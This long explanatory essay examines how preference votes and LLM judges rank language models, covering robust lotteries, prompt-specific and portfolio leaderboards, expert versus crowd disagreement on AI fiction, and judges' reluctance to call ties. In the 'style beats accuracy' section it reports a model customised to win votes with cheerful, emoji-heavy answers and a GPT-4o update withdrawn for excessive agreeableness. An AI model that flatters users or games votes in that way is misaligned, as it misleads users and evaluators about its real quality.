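If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, X beats Z in the combined count with 50.6%. X is then unbeaten, so the maximal lottery always uses it. If English speakers cast 49%, Z beats X with 50.6%, and the lottery uses X and Z about half the time each, with 1% left for Y. Reducing English speakers' share of the votes by two percentage points therefore moves about half of the probability from X to Z, the model they like least. The Bradley–Terry ranking puts X first, Y second and Z last in both cases.

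Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which do as well as possible in the worst case over a range of possible voter populations. If that range runs from entirely English-speaking to entirely Spanish-speaking, the best mix in the example uses X two thirds of the time and Y one third. The table shows how each mix does against its toughest opponent, counting a model's result against itself as 50%.

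| Mix | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 50% | 20% |
| X, Y and Z equally | 30% | 50% |
| X two thirds, Y one third | 40% | 40% |

The example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because voters with consistent rankings can't produce an 80–20 circle. Each such voter agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three percentages can't average more than 67%. To reach 80–20, many Spanish speakers would need to have circular preferences themselves.

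On the Arena votes in four languages, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust one also gave some to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On held-out votes, the robust lotteries had higher win rates in the languages where win rates had been lowest, and slightly lower win rates in the languages where they had been highest. Win rates also fell less between the votes used for fitting and the held-out votes, by 2 percentage points instead of about 6. These results are better evidence of real differences between languages than the single pairs with a handful of votes, but spreading the probability also protects against a model that was just lucky in the votes used for fitting.

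A company that knows the user's language can do better than a robust lottery. In the example, always using X for English speakers and an equal mix for Spanish speakers guarantees 50% in both groups, compared with 40% under the robust lottery. Robust lotteries are more useful when the company can't tell who belongs to which group, or when it wants a shortlist that covers every group. They also protect only the groups the analyst has defined, so a robust lottery for four languages gives no specific protection to older users.

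### A ranking for each prompt

If different models win on different kinds of prompts, one can keep the Bradley–Terry formula but let each model's score depend on the prompt, as *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* does. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to predict these scores, using up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. It learns from similar prompts, so it can rank the models for a prompt that nobody has voted on.

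The team tested the method on 41,507 votes that weren't used to train it. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than giving every outcome the same probability. Using prompt-specific scores improved the predictions further, by several times as much. Much of the disagreement that an overall win rate hides must therefore come from differences between prompts. For example, the method estimated that OpenAI's o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story.

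In January 2025 the team turned this into a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. They entered four versions on Arena, which took part in 8,616 comparisons in total. All four scored higher than Gemini-Exp-1206, the strongest single model available to them. The best version led it by 25 points, a win rate of about 54%. When each of the two was scored on its own weakest category of prompts, the lead was 51 points, or about 57%. The team couldn't explain why its second-smallest version did best, so some of its 25-point lead was probably luck.

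The router shows that prompt-specific rankings are useful in practice, but they don't solve the problem of the two camps, because a score for one prompt is still an average over everyone who might have written it. The tenant who wants a firm message and the tenant who wants a friendly one can type the same prompt, and the method would recommend the same model to both. Frick and colleagues suggest averaging the rankings over a person's past prompts to make a personal leaderboard. This would capture what the person asks about, but it would capture their taste only to the extent that it shows in how they write their prompts.

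### Letting users set the weights

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes into 400 topics and grouped these into 53 broader categories. They built a website that recalculates the ranking after users select categories and decide how much each should count.

A merged ranking depends on the mix of prompts, and Arena's mix is unusual because about 30% of its prompts concern programming and AI. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons on those topics and 45% on everything else, while model B wins 50% and 55%. With Arena's mix, B leads by 53.5% to 49.5%. For a company whose users ask about those topics 80% of the time, A leads by 57% to 51%.

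In most categories, the models ranked in a similar order to the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for server administration and home maintenance, but only 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 of 168 decisive votes. With 53 categories and dozens of models, some large deviations will occur by chance, but MiniMax-M1's result in mathematics is far too large to be one of them.

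The team showed the site to ten people who had built or evaluated AI systems and concluded that it can make the rankings more transparent. Ten interviews can show that people understand and like such a tool, but not that it leads to better model choices.

Like *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, the site reweights prompts but still merges the voters within each category. HUMAINE's results allow voters to be reweighted too. A company with mostly older customers could start from the ranking for people aged 55 and over, if it accepts the wider margins of error.

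### A small portfolio

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) replace the single ranking with a small set of rankings called a portfolio. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings to different parts of the Arena data, such as votes on Thai prompts or on creative writing in Portuguese. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner a high enough probability, such as at least 65%. They then searched for the smallest set of rankings that together cover almost every vote.

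Five rankings together covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking. But five random rankings would cover 97% if the gaps between the models' scores were wide enough, because each favours the actual winner of a vote half the time, and all five are wrong only once in 32 votes. Moondra and colleagues' conclusion that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters" therefore doesn't follow from the high coverage.

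The rankings they selected tend to have wide gaps between scores, because many come from small groups. The researchers accepted any group with at least 50 votes, though there were 52 models to rank. With so few votes, some models win or lose every comparison, and their scores become extreme. For the same reason, the much larger spread of scores within languages is weak evidence that people who share a language agree. The researchers also tested the rankings on the same votes used to fit them, which favours small groups.

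Two of their other figures are less alarming than they sound. They report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning each is matched by an opposite vote on the same two models. An average split of 64–36 is enough to produce this. They also say that the top 50 models on Arena in May 2026, which were within 50 points of each other, were nearly indistinguishable because the first would beat the last only 53% of the time. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point gap means the first would win 57% of the time.

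A portfolio makes more sense for models than for rankings. Three of the top five models in the overall ranking were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team estimated that adding the second of these to the first raised the share of votes covered only from 10.6% to 11.3%, because people who disliked one mostly disliked the other. Six models chosen to complement each other covered about 39% or 61% of votes, depending on the method, while the top six in the overall ranking covered 21%.

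These percentages are rough because nobody voted on more than two models per prompt, so the team had to infer what each voter would think of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covered 10.6% or 16.2% of the votes, depending on which set of rankings they used. The general point, that a user who dislikes the best model is unlikely to like a near-copy of it, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### The case for one ranking

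All these alternatives take more effort to read than a list from best to worst. A company that can deploy only one model has to choose for everyone, and the average is a sensible place to start. Frick and colleagues describe the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking as the best leaderboard on average, and their method reduces to it if the scores can't vary with the prompt. With two camps, A is also a defensible choice because any other single model would lose to it 60–40.

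The differences between groups may also matter less at the top of a ranking than further down. In HUMAINE, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall after Petrova and colleagues weighted the groups by the census. A company that chose it would have had a model that the older groups ranked first and that was still strong among the younger groups.

The most practical argument for merging voters is that finer rankings have fewer votes behind each score. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, had 4,255 votes and a margin of error of 10 points. Splitting those votes equally among 22 groups, the number in HUMAINE, would leave each group with about 190 votes and a margin of nearly 50 points. The 30 best models were within 45 points of each other, so hardly any of their order would still be reliable.

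Narrow topics have the same problem. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are requests for help with SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total to rank models on SQL alone. Jung and colleagues found that the more topics they distinguished, the more often the models' margins of error overlapped. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* addresses this by also using votes on similar prompts, and HUMAINE by moving small groups' scores towards the overall score. Both methods work only to the extent that the added votes are similar to the topic's or group's own.

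Someone who searches enough groups will also find, for almost any model, a group that ranks it first. An evaluator who wants separate rankings should therefore choose the groups before looking at the votes, as Prolific did, and use only a few.

The argument for a single ranking is much weaker when a company can offer several models. The company would do better to choose the second model by asking the people who disliked the first, but the overall ranking doesn't record who they are.

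## Is the output with more votes the better one?

Suppose 90 of 100 tenants choose the firm message to the landlord. Few tenants lose out if the company sends it, but it may still not be the better message, because "better" can mean three things. It can mean that voters liked the message more, which the count shows. It can mean that the message helps tenants get the deposit back, which nobody knows until the landlord replies. It can also mean that the message is more correct or better made, for instance if it correctly says that scuffs count as ordinary wear where the tenant lives.

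One of these claims can be true while another is false. A landlord may find the firm message rude and refuse to negotiate. A message that misstates the law may work anyway, because the landlord doesn't know the law either. To conclude more than which output voters liked, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a check of the facts or a record of what happened afterwards. People argue most about what votes on literary writing mean, because it offers no comparable facts to check or outcome to record.

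### Five passages in a newspaper quiz

In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. It asked which of two short passages reads better, as FlowingData (2026) describes it. One passage in each of the five pairs came from a well-known author and the other from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Times had asked Claude to pick a piece of strong writing and "craft its own version using its own voice", according to the instructions quoted in *AI or Humans?* (2026). The essay *Problems with AI prose* gives the results:

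| Human passage | Chose the human author | Chose Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors* reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and 54% preferred the AI passages. The 54% may be the percentage of readers who chose Claude at least three times out of five. It can't be the average of Claude's five vote shares, which is 51.2%. With so many voters, chance moves a vote share by only about a third of a percentage point, so the even results for McCarthy and Le Guin aren't due to too few votes.

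Readers may have clear preferences even when the vote is split. *Problems with AI prose* expresses a strong preference for the human passage in every pair, with perhaps some hesitation over Sagan. A commenter on the essay also chose the human passage all five times, without knowing several of the authors. Of four friends and acquaintances of the essay's writer, three chose it three times and one chose it four times.

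A perfect score by itself is weak evidence that a reader has firm tastes. If every reader's five choices were unrelated, 2.6% would still choose the human author every time, or about 2,200 of the 86,000. But the same totals could come from readers with firm tastes. As many as 35% could have chosen the human author every time and another 44% Claude every time, leaving only 21% who ever switched. We would need to know how many readers got each score from zero to five to tell which is closer to the truth.

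Some of the disagreement is reasoned. McCarthy's character says that war endures whatever men think of it, and adds, "As well ask men what they think of stone." The quiz's closing message to some readers cited this sentence as an example of a clunky phrase. *Problems with AI prose* praises the comparison because stone, like war, was there before people and doesn't depend on their opinion. It also criticizes Claude's answer to Mantel because none of its seven sentences supports another. A commenter thought the same answer was really good and took its ambiguities to be deliberate.

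The 65% vote for Claude over Sagan doesn't show which passage is better written, because the two make different points. Sagan argues that the awe people feel at the universe is a spiritual feeling. Claude's passage is about how the calcium in our bones formed inside stars. Readers may have found that idea, which Sagan had made famous, more striking. The subjects differ even more in other pairs. Bishop's speaker catches an old fish, while in Claude's version two people bury an owl. A vote on such a pair mixes a judgment of the writing with a preference for the subject.

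Claude also chose the human passages, and *AI or Humans?* objects that not all of them are especially good. Readers of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of them at once. FlowingData adds that passages this short don't need sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. The quiz compares only a few sentences at a time, so it provides little evidence about who writes better novels.

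A more basic objection is that readers may have voted for whichever passage they thought was human. Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that people do this because they want to prefer human writing. Read cites a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people told AI poems from human ones with 46.6% accuracy, slightly worse than guessing. Porter and Machery suggest that readers thought the simpler AI poems were human and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. If Read is right, an even vote means that Claude's passages matched readers' idea of human writing about as well as the human passages did.

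Beliefs about authorship clearly affect ratings. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes research in which readers often rated AI stories higher until they learned who had written them. But this doesn't show that readers who aren't told who wrote a text start by guessing. A better test of Read's idea is to ask readers about quality without telling them which texts humans wrote.

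### The same pairs before experts and other readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran such a test with two groups of readers. Writers trained in leading American creative writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, did the same task. The writers and models had to cover the same content, so the subject couldn't decide the vote as it could in the Times quiz. In a second round, the researchers used a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 authors, which they had trained further on that author's complete works.

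The judges were 28 writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) background and 516 college-educated general readers. The MFA writers also wrote the human passages, but never judged their own. The two groups made 10,920 forced choices about which passage was better written or closer to the author's style. The paper reports odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than the vote shares do. For example, an odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to AI winning 27% of the votes. The table gives the vote shares and kappa for agreement within each group.

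| | AI's share, MFA readers | AI's share, general readers | Kappa, MFA readers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: better written | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted models: closer in style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Further-trained model: better written | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Further-trained model: closer in style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

In the first row, the two groups have opposite majorities on the same kind of pairs. Voters on a website visited mostly by general readers would rate the AI passages as better, while a jury of MFA writers would rate them as worse, and neither result would be due to chance.

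The majorities also differ in how much the readers agreed with each other. On the quality of prompted AI writing, two MFA readers agreed on roughly 77% of pairs. Two general readers agreed on about 55%, when chance would give 51%. The general readers' 57% is therefore a slight lean in a group that hardly agreed about any particular passage. Some of them may have clicked carelessly, but that wouldn't explain the lean. Read's explanation doesn't fit easily either, because nobody told these readers which passages came from a machine, though they may have suspected.

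*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons that expert and lay judges gave. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity. Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and about how these served the meaning. Both sets of qualities are reasonable to want in a text. A publisher of airport thrillers may care more about the lay judges' reasons, and a literary magazine about the experts'.

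The same paper reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases against prompted models, while the first table row implies 73%. The 82.7% is higher because it counts pairs on which a majority of the three experts chose the human text, rather than individual votes. If three independent judges each choose the human text 73% of the time, the majority chooses it about 82% of the time.

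The experts' votes don't settle which output is better. Their agreement shows that they apply a common standard, but that standard may partly reflect the fashion in their group, since they were all aged 25 to 35, lived in the United States and had mostly gone through similar programmes. The more confidently an automatic detector classified a passage as AI-written, the less the experts liked it, while general readers showed no such penalty. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. The rest could come from other weaknesses in the writing, or the experts could have recognised passages as AI-written and marked them down for it.

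After the further training, the experts narrowly preferred the AI passages, and the detector flagged only 3% of them, down from 97%. The models had evidently lacked something they could learn from an author's books. After revealing what the writers had chosen, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them. Some no longer trusted their judgment. Others decided that the value of writing lies in the process and the intention behind it, which a blind vote can't measure.

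Studies of AI fiction conflict partly because they ask different people. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes of mood, and trained a statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher. The readers fell into two groups according to which features mattered most. One group, mostly non-experts, paid attention to readability and rich vocabulary. The other group, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and the course of emotions.

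That fits the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon's judges gave. But experts and lay readers judged different stories, since each of the five collections used only one kind of reader. For example, business students rated film synopses on qualities such as readability, while critics assessed other stories for creativity. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the texts and the questions asked.

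Experts and crowds also disagree about replies to people in distress. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations in which experts typically considered the reply dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowd annotator thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. The 48% would be lower with fewer annotators, because one such annotator is enough for a conversation to count, but the contrast with the experts is still large. A user who feels understood by such a reply might well vote for it.

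However, experts agree more on some qualities than others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies for how much they soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing. If endorsing here means siding with the user, even experts struggle to agree on when support becomes flattery.

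A one-sided vote is a better guide to expert opinion than a divided one, at least when people are applying a definition. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous and on 71.8% of those where it was split. The same may not hold for preferences, because a crowd may unanimously like an answer when everyone missed the same mistake.

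### When style beats accuracy

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had people compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Readers can see at once that an answer is short, but to notice a factual error they have to know the subject or look something up.

A developer who wants votes can exploit this. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised for the site in April 2025 wrote long, cheerful answers with many emojis, and it ranked second. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it. Both were versions of the same model, so they presumably differed much less in knowledge than in rank. The ranking correctly reflected voters' preference for the customised version, but anyone who took second place as a sign of superior knowledge or reasoning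 was misled.

People can approve of a response because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively agreeable. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

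The more developers train for approval, the less a vote reveals about other qualities. Read points out that a side-by-side quiz closely resembles the comparisons used in training, so language models have in effect been trained for it. This training may also have made them less original. Marco and colleagues cite research that measured originality by how far a text can be pieced together from snippets on the web. Training on human preferences lowered the models' originality on this measure by about 30%.

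Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded in more detail what is associated with winning a vote in *DSArena*. On their site, a user submits a data set and a question, and two AI agents each analyse the data and write a report, 13 pages long on average. The user then votes without knowing which models wrote the reports. The researchers collected 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models.

The analysis uses a Bradley–Terry model with nine extra terms for features of the two reports and of the work behind them. The last column of the table gives the multiplier on a report's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of a feature and everything else in the model is equal. With a multiplier of 1.68, a report that would otherwise win 50% of the time wins 63% of the time.

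| Feature | How often the report with more of it won | Multiplier of the odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 57% | 1.68 (1.36–2.14) |
| Running time | 69% | 1.59 (1.29–1.99) |
| Tables | 69% | 1.58 (1.34–1.91) |
| Generated files | 67% | 1.24 (1.01–1.57) |
| Words | 68% | 0.81 (0.52–1.26) |
| Pages | 50% | 0.73 (0.45–1.14) |

Wordier reports won more than two thirds of the time, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for figures, tables and the other features. Longer running time remained an advantage, even though users had to wait longer. The agent may have used the extra time to analyze more thoroughly, or users may associate waiting with thoroughness, as Scale AI suspects its own voters do.

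None of the nine features measures whether the analysis is right. If careful agents also draw more charts, the multiplier for figures partly reflects careful work. Users ticked at least one reason for their choice in 1,751 of the votes. They ticked "more complete" in 61% of these, "more accurate" in 48% and "better charts" in 32%. Claude Opus 5 was first overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol was first when Sun and colleagues counted only votes in which the user had called the winner more accurate.

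Comparisons are more telling when one report has the better charts and the other is more correct. Sun and colleagues took 500 of the comparisons and found 37 where three LLM judges agreed that this was the case. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of the 37 (40.5%). In one case, the reports analyzed survival data, which record the time until an event happens. The user chose the report with the stronger charts, although the other report handled incomplete follow-up properly and didn't mistake the lack of a significant difference for proof that there was none.

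With 37 cases, the 95% interval runs from 26% to 57%, so users may have been as likely to choose the correct report as the attractive one. Also, no human statistician checked which report was more correct. Still, if correctness mattered most to these users and they could recognise it, they should have chosen the more correct report far more than half the time.

### The case for trusting the vote

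For many requests, being liked is part of what makes an output good. An expert can't show that a joke is good if nobody finds it funny, and a birthday poem is meant to please the person who receives it. Calling the output with more votes worse requires some other standard, and for such requests it isn't obvious where that standard would come from. Even MFA readers disagreed about which passage was better written in roughly a quarter of the pairs.

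Style can also help people understand an output. Sun and colleagues suggest that users analysing their own problems often want to find the main results quickly, and that good figures and tables make this easier than dense text does. A correct analysis is of little use to someone who can't find its conclusion. Controlling for style can remove the benefit of a clear layout from a model's score.

Users say they care about correctness, though they can still fail to notice mistakes. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people, nearly all with a technical background, how they judge the outputs of language models. Of these, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the output fits into their work. Caoui's estimates from Arena votes also suggest that voters value correctness, since models with higher scores on knowledge tests appealed to voters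 on every kind of prompt.

The most direct evidence comes from Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues. Two graduate students fact-checked the outputs from battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, then cast their own votes without seeing the original ones. Chiang and colleagues concluded that crowd votes agree well with expert judgment.

| GPT-4 Turbo against | Crowd agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, crowd | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, each expert |
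|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Someone who chose it every time, without reading anything, would have agreed with the first expert in about 89% of the battles against Llama 2 (the exact figure depends on how one treats ties), compared with 73% for the crowd. This strategy would also have agreed with the expert more often than the crowd did in the other three comparisons. The data therefore support the claim that the crowd identifies the better model, but they are much weaker evidence that it identifies the better output for a particular prompt.

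Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the experts mostly to prompts without a single right answer, where one can argue for either output. They think the crowd agreed less with the experts mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The win rates fit this explanation. Both experts gave GPT-4 Turbo a larger lead than the crowd did, as one would expect if some voters had missed errors in the weaker models' answers. The missed errors made the gap look smaller in these two match-ups without changing which model was ahead, but they could change the order of two closely matched models.

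Voters' judgments are most authoritative on whether an output serves their own purpose, especially if they wrote the prompt. Which answer is better can depend on who is asking. Itzhak and colleagues had LLM judges compare GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on standard programming problems from the point of view of different users. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons for a beginner and 91% for an advanced programmer.

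When the researchers also rewrote the problems as each user might have phrased them, GPT-5.1's win rate rose to 77% for the beginner and fell to 58% for the advanced programmer. Rewording them without reference to the user changed little. No real beginners took part, so the exact figures may reflect how language models imagine beginners more than what real beginners prefer. But they illustrate why a general verdict on which model writes better code may not help a particular programmer much.

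Even the person who wrote the prompt usually votes too early to know whether the output worked. The tenant trying to get a deposit back votes before sending the message, and a programmer may vote before running the code. Both are predicting that the output will be useful, and a confident tone can influence that prediction. To find out which message works, an evaluator could ask the tenants again a month later, when they know whether they got their deposits back.

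## Can a language model stand in for voters who disagree?

Asking a thousand tenants about the two messages to the landlord takes days, while a language model can compare them in seconds. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the prompt and both outputs and picks the better one. LLM judges are also cheap. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) spent about $157 on 60,000 verdicts, or about a quarter of a cent each.

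Others use a reward model, as Arena's AutoEval does. Arena says AutoEval can rank a new model in under an hour. To test it, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and scored the models released after that. The ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the one from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval ranked the better one higher over 90% of the time.

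A language model can replace voters quite well for ranking, where it only has to favour the same models as they do on average. Replacing their votes on a single prompt is harder, because the language model also has to show whether people would agree with each other.

### Firm choices on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which record each annotator's judgment of the same pair. They gave an LLM judge pairs on which annotators had agreed or disagreed, and counted how often it picked a winner.

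| Annotators' view of the pair | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better output | 73% | 65% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 43% | 52% |
| Diverged | 74% | 57% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76% | 65% |

The judge named a winner less often when most annotators saw a tie, so it could partly detect near-indifference. But it named a winner as often on the most divided pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, so it didn't detect opposed tastes.

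Reward models had the same weakness. One was trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores it predicted for the two outputs differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they mostly saw a tie, and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. A developer who trains a language model on such scores rewards it almost as much for pleasing one side as for pleasing everyone.

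Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. That goes too far, because a pair counts as divided even if three of four annotators preferred the same output, and a judge that picks that output correctly predicts the majority. A tie would also make the two messages to the landlord look interchangeable, even though many tenants care which one they send. A predicted vote share, with some measure of how strongly people feel, would be more useful than naming a winner or calling a tie.

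### Refusals and requests for clarification

A judge that always picks a side can put some kinds of output at a lasting disadvantage. On divided MultiPref pairs where one output did what the user asked and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant output 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both outputs refused, it preferred refusals that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek professional help. Those that plainly stated they couldn't comply won 22% of the time and lost 71%.

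The judge also gave lower scores to outputs that asked what the user meant. On a set of unclear prompts, these outputs averaged 6.94 out of 10, while outputs that answered several possible readings of the prompt averaged 8.48.

The same thing happened in WildBench, a test that uses an LLM judge on real users' prompts. Zhang and colleagues used one of their own reward models to pick the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant output every time. In six others, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different output in five of those.

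These numbers are small, and a preference for compliance may simply match what most annotators wanted. The preference still matters to a company that wants its model to refuse whenever a reasonable person might object, because the model will lose points for refusing, however well it does so. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divided prompts from tests of general ability.

### Training on the range of opinions

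Zhang and colleagues used every annotator's answer to train a reward model that gives each output an average value and a spread. The model treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two outputs' values as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. The area under the bell curve of differences in each range gives the predicted fraction of annotators who would choose that answer.

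Another version predicts how likely an output is to get each rating from 1 to 5. It multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5, so an output gets a high disagreement score if some people would love it and others would hate it.

The researchers measured detection with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen, strongly divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed, so guessing gives 0.5.

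| | Ordinary reward model | Model of the distribution | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.458 | 0.615 (average and spread) | 0.157 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.489 | 0.648 (marks from 1 to 5) | 0.159 |

Even with this gain of about 0.16, detection is still poor. If the division scores of agreed and divided pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.648 means that a filter that wrongly flags 10% of agreed pairs catches only about 23% of divided ones.

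More labels alone didn't help. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on every individual vote had an AUROC of 0.438, lower than one trained only on the majority's choice, although in principle it could have learned to predict 50% for an evenly divided pair.

AutoEval also gives each output a single score, and it turns the difference between two scores into a fractional vote. A difference of 0.4 counts as 60% of a vote for the higher-scoring output and 40% for the other. Arena's votes can show whether outputs with a predicted vote share of 60% win about 60% of the time. But they would also win that often if half of them had true vote shares of 90% and the other half 30%. Because Arena has only one voter per prompt, its votes can't show how well the fractions match the division among voters on any particular prompt.

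### How often judges call a tie

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 judged 5,103 single-turn battles between models that search the web. Voters had declared a tie in 20.5% of them and called both outputs bad in another 11.4%, while GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%. Its tie rate, calculated from the other counts, was roughly 9% in battles where the voter had picked no winner and 2% in the rest.

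The instructions partly explain this, because they called for a tie when both outputs cited the same sources and said nearly the same thing. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, but the newer GPT-5 was no more likely to call ties in a test by Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of outputs, with a tie as one of the options, and chose a tie 3.9% of the time.

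When GPT-5 instead gave each output a separate mark from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the same pairs tied. It used only about 20 different marks, so a tie doesn't mean it found the two outputs equally good. On the tied pairs for which Landesberg's reference scores favoured one output, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time when it compared the two directly, and 78.5% of all its answers were correct. An evaluator can therefore get almost any number of ties from the same judge by changing the question.

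Han and Kim used newer judges and showed each judge every pair twice, reversing the order of the outputs the second time. They recorded a tie unless the judge chose the same output both times. Between 11.6% and 22.1% of the results were ties by this rule, but the judges declared a tie in both orders on about 1% of pairs or fewer. Nearly all the recorded ties came from judges that changed their answer when the order changed. A judge may do this because the choice is close or because it is biased towards one position.

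Language models aren't always this decisive. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offered them the answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" on questions about law. Most models differed from annotators most often by choosing this answer when the annotator picked a side. The models also hesitated on the same kinds of questions as people did. Perhaps they are more likely to label a question hard than to call two different texts equal.

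### Five judges, one set of votes

Han and Kim had five models judge 4,000 Arena battles among nine models from 2025, using only battles in which the voter had chosen one of the outputs. They wrote down their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the verdicts, although they later dropped a sixth judge. The last column of the table shows how many of the 36 pairs of models each judge's ranking orders differently from the voters' ranking. A random ranking would reverse about 18.

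| Judge | Ties after both orders | Tie in both orders | Pairs of models in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.9% | 0.7% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.5% | 0.5% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.6% | 1.0% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13.3% | 0.9% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22.1% | 0.6% | 15 |

The ranking therefore depends heavily on the judge, and a more powerful judge doesn't necessarily agree with the voters more often. Claude Opus 5.5 may apply stricter standards than the voters do, so its lower agreement doesn't show that its verdicts are worse. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

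For 22 of 23 pairs of models with a clear difference, 25 verdicts from either of the two judges closest to the voters were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably. Eight of the pairs took 50 or more human votes. A judge's verdicts vary less than those of 25 different people because they all reflect one set of preferences.

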